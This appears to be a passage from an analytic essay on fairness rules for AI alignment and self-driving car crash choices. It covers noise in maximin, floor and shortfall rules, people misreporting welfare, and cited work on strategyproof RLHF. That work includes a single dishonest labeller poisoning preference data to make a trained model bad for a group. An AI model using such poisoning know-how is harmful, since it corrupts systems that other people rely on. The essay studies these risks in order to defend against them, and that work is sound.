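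Ding and colleagues' method can also give extra priority to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. With the setting they tested, someone whose representation score is 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as someone whose score is 0.9. If there is only one maximin allocation, the method selects it when the priority is steep enough. In simulations with mostly synthetic preferences, Ding and colleagues replaced the AI's guesses with correct labels for 20% of comparisons. This closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on the guesses and one trained only on correct labels.

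*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximises one objective while keeping others above set thresholds. These thresholds apply to objectives, but a developer could turn them into floors for groups of people by treating each group's reward as a separate objective. Brodkey and colleagues pursue guarantees for each group in terms of distortion, which measures how far a system falls short of the best achievable average utility. Because such a guarantee is relative, a system can meet it and still leave a group with very low utility if the best achievable is itself very low.

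A developer who wants to promise an absolute minimum first has to know which minimums are possible. By the result above, that means solving the maximin problem, even if the developer then chooses a lower minimum.

### Noise in the minimum

Suppose 100 people are equally well off, and a system measures each person's welfare with an independent, standard normal error, so a typical error is about one point. The average of the 100 readings will usually be within 0.2 points of the true value, but the lowest reading will be about 2.5 points too low. With 1,000 people the lowest reading will be about 3.2 points too low, and with a million it will be nearly 5 points too low.

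A maximin system treats whoever has the lowest reading as the worst off. In this example, that person had the unluckiest measurement. If the system measures everyone again next month, somebody else will probably have the lowest reading, and the system will move its help to them.

The noise can also lead the system to choose worse policies. Suppose the system knows that a familiar policy puts all 100 people at exactly 10. A new policy would put everybody at 12, but the system's estimates for it have the same error as before. There is about a 90% chance that at least one of those estimates will be below 10. If that happens, a system using maximin will reject the new policy even though it is better for everyone. A system that maximized the sum would almost never make this mistake.

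When people's true levels differ, the lowest reading carries some information. Suppose true levels vary about as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Among 100 people, the lowest reading is then about 3.5 points below the mean on average, but that person's true level is only about 1.8 points below it. The person who is truly worst off is about 2.5 points below the mean. If one person is ten points worse off than everyone else, the system will almost certainly identify them. Measurement error misleads a system using maximin mainly when people near the bottom are close together, which is common in a large population.

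A system can correct for part of this by moving each reading towards the average, halfway in the example. The correction should be larger for people the system knows less about. Without it, maximin tends to pick out whoever has the least reliable data.

Grouping people reduces the error but makes small groups more likely to be identified as the worst off. Suppose that ten groups have ten members each, another ten have 1,000 each, and all twenty are equally well off. The lowest estimated average among the small groups will be about 0.5 too low, and the lowest among the large groups only about 0.05, so the "worst-off group" will nearly always be a small one. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* judges policies by the least favourable rewards that fit the data, which has a similar effect because the range of rewards that fit is widest for groups with little data. That caution may be sensible, but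 it focuses on the group with the least data, which may not be the worst off.

A floor is much less sensitive to noise than maximin when everyone is well above the floor. If 100 people are all at 20 and the floor is 10, measurement errors of a point or two change nothing, but maximin would still prioritize whoever has the lowest reading.

Floors also do poorly near the line. If everyone is at 12.5, there is a 46% chance that at least one person's reading falls below 10 and the system rejects an acceptable policy. Missing someone who is below the line is more dangerous. A person who is really at 9 has a 16% chance of a reading above 10, and the system would then not protect them. A designer could cut the chance of missing that person to about 0.1% by requiring readings of at least 12, but the system would then reject almost every policy that puts all 100 people at 12.5.

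Shortfall rules respond more gradually, but noise inflates their totals too. If 100 people are exactly at the line, the system will record a false combined shortfall of about 40 points. This does little harm when the system compares two policies it measures equally well, because the false shortfalls mostly cancel. If it measures only one policy precisely, it may prefer that policy even when it leaves one person at 0, a real shortfall of 10, and the other policy leaves nobody below the line.

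### What people gain by misreporting

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. People may also have reasons to lie when a system asks how they would fare, and those reasons depend on which rule the system follows.

Under the utilitarian sum, people can gain by exaggerating how much a policy helps them. Person 1 could claim to be at 200 under policy D, which would raise D's total to 236, above A's. Under maximin, they can gain by claiming to be badly off under the policies they don't want. Suppose person 4, who would be at 90 under A, claims to be at 0 under B, C and D. The lowest reported level is then 2 for A, 0 for B, C and D, and 1 for E, so maximin and leximin both choose A. Person 4 rises from 20 to 90, and person 1, whom the rule should protect, falls from 7 to 2.

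The headcount rule limits how much one person can achieve by misreporting, because one report can change a policy's count by only one. With a threshold of 10, the rule chooses E when everyone is honest. If person 4 falsely claims to have enough only under A, then A and E tie with two people each. But the rule encourages some people to hide how badly off they are. Suppose the system can give somebody three more points. A person at 1 gets no priority, since three points would not bring them to 10, but they would get priority if they claimed to be at 8.

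With a plain shortfall rule, someone at 12 gains by claiming to be at 7, because all three points of the benefit would then count as reducing a shortfall. They gain nothing more by claiming to be at 1. If the rule squares shortfalls, every further exaggeration increases their priority.

Under a floor constraint, a false report can rule out a policy but cannot rescue one that leaves somebody else below the floor. Policy A leaves person 1 at 2, so with a floor of 5 it fails whatever person 4 claims. But if person 4 claims to be at 0 under B, C and D, no policy passes, and the result depends on the fallback. If the fallback minimises the plain shortfall from 5, it selects A, with a reported shortfall of 3, and the lie succeeds. If the fallback is a fixed policy that person 4 dislikes, person 4 gains nothing by lying.

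In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study people who lie when making the choices used to train language models. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian method in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* is strategyproof. They also show that, under the utilitarian method, a single dishonest labeller can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

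With $k$ labellers, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule can be terrible for everyone else, and the second is terrible when both options are bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences on each feature. Under fairly strong assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as the data grow, and the system approaches the highest average welfare. Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median does not depend on how extreme an outlier is. For the same reason, it cannot reflect one person's extreme need, so it is a poor replacement for maximin.

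A better defence is to base protection on things others can check, such as income, medical records and access to housing. These are harder to fake than a reported welfare level, although they are less complete measures of how someone fares. Being easier to check is one advantage of Rawls's primary goods that does not depend on his theory of justice.

### Maximin in a collision

Self-driving cars provide a test of maximin in single decisions. In "A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2017), Derek Leben proposed that a car facing an unavoidable crash should estimate each person's probability of survival under each possible manoeuvre, then choose by maximin. He argued that self-interested people would agree to this rule behind a veil of ignorance. Woodgate and Ajmeri reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing in "Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems" (2022),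 and noted that a system needs a definition of welfare before it can apply any such principle. Leben's definition, the probability of survival, is unusually clear, and people on the road cannot misreport it because the car estimates it.

The algorithm is attractive in some cases. Suppose that if the car goes straight, a pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival and the five passengers have a 99% chance each. If it swerves, the pedestrian has a 90% chance and the passengers have 80% each. Going straight causes slightly fewer expected deaths, 1.0 against 1.1, but makes the pedestrian's death almost certain. Maximin requires swerving, and many people would agree.

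Geoff Keeling objected in "Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles" (2018) that the algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. A hypothetical case supports his objection. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a motorcyclist a 10% chance of survival and ten other people a 99% chance each. Another raises the motorcyclist's chance to 11% but lowers everyone else's to 20%. Maximin requires the second manoeuvre, even though it raises expected deaths from 1.0 to about 8.9.

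This is the downward objection with lives at stake, and the veil of ignorance does not help Leben answer it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would have a 91% chance of survival under the first manoeuvre and a 19% chance under the second, so a purely self-interested person would choose the first. Rawls's own conditions for maximin also fail here, because the car has estimates of the probabilities, the difference between 20% and 99% matters greatly to the people above the minimum, and both manoeuvres leave somebody almost certain to die. The estimates are a further problem, because no car could reliably tell a 10% chance of survival from an 11% chance in the moment before a crash.

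A floor handles both cases better. Suppose the car must give everyone at least a 50% chance of survival if it can, and otherwise minimises the unweighted total shortfall from 50%. In the pedestrian case, only swerving meets the floor. In the motorcyclist case, neither manoeuvre does. The total shortfall is 40 percentage points for the first manoeuvre and 339 for the second, so the car chooses the first. The 50% line is arbitrary, but any floor from 21% to 80% would give the same results.
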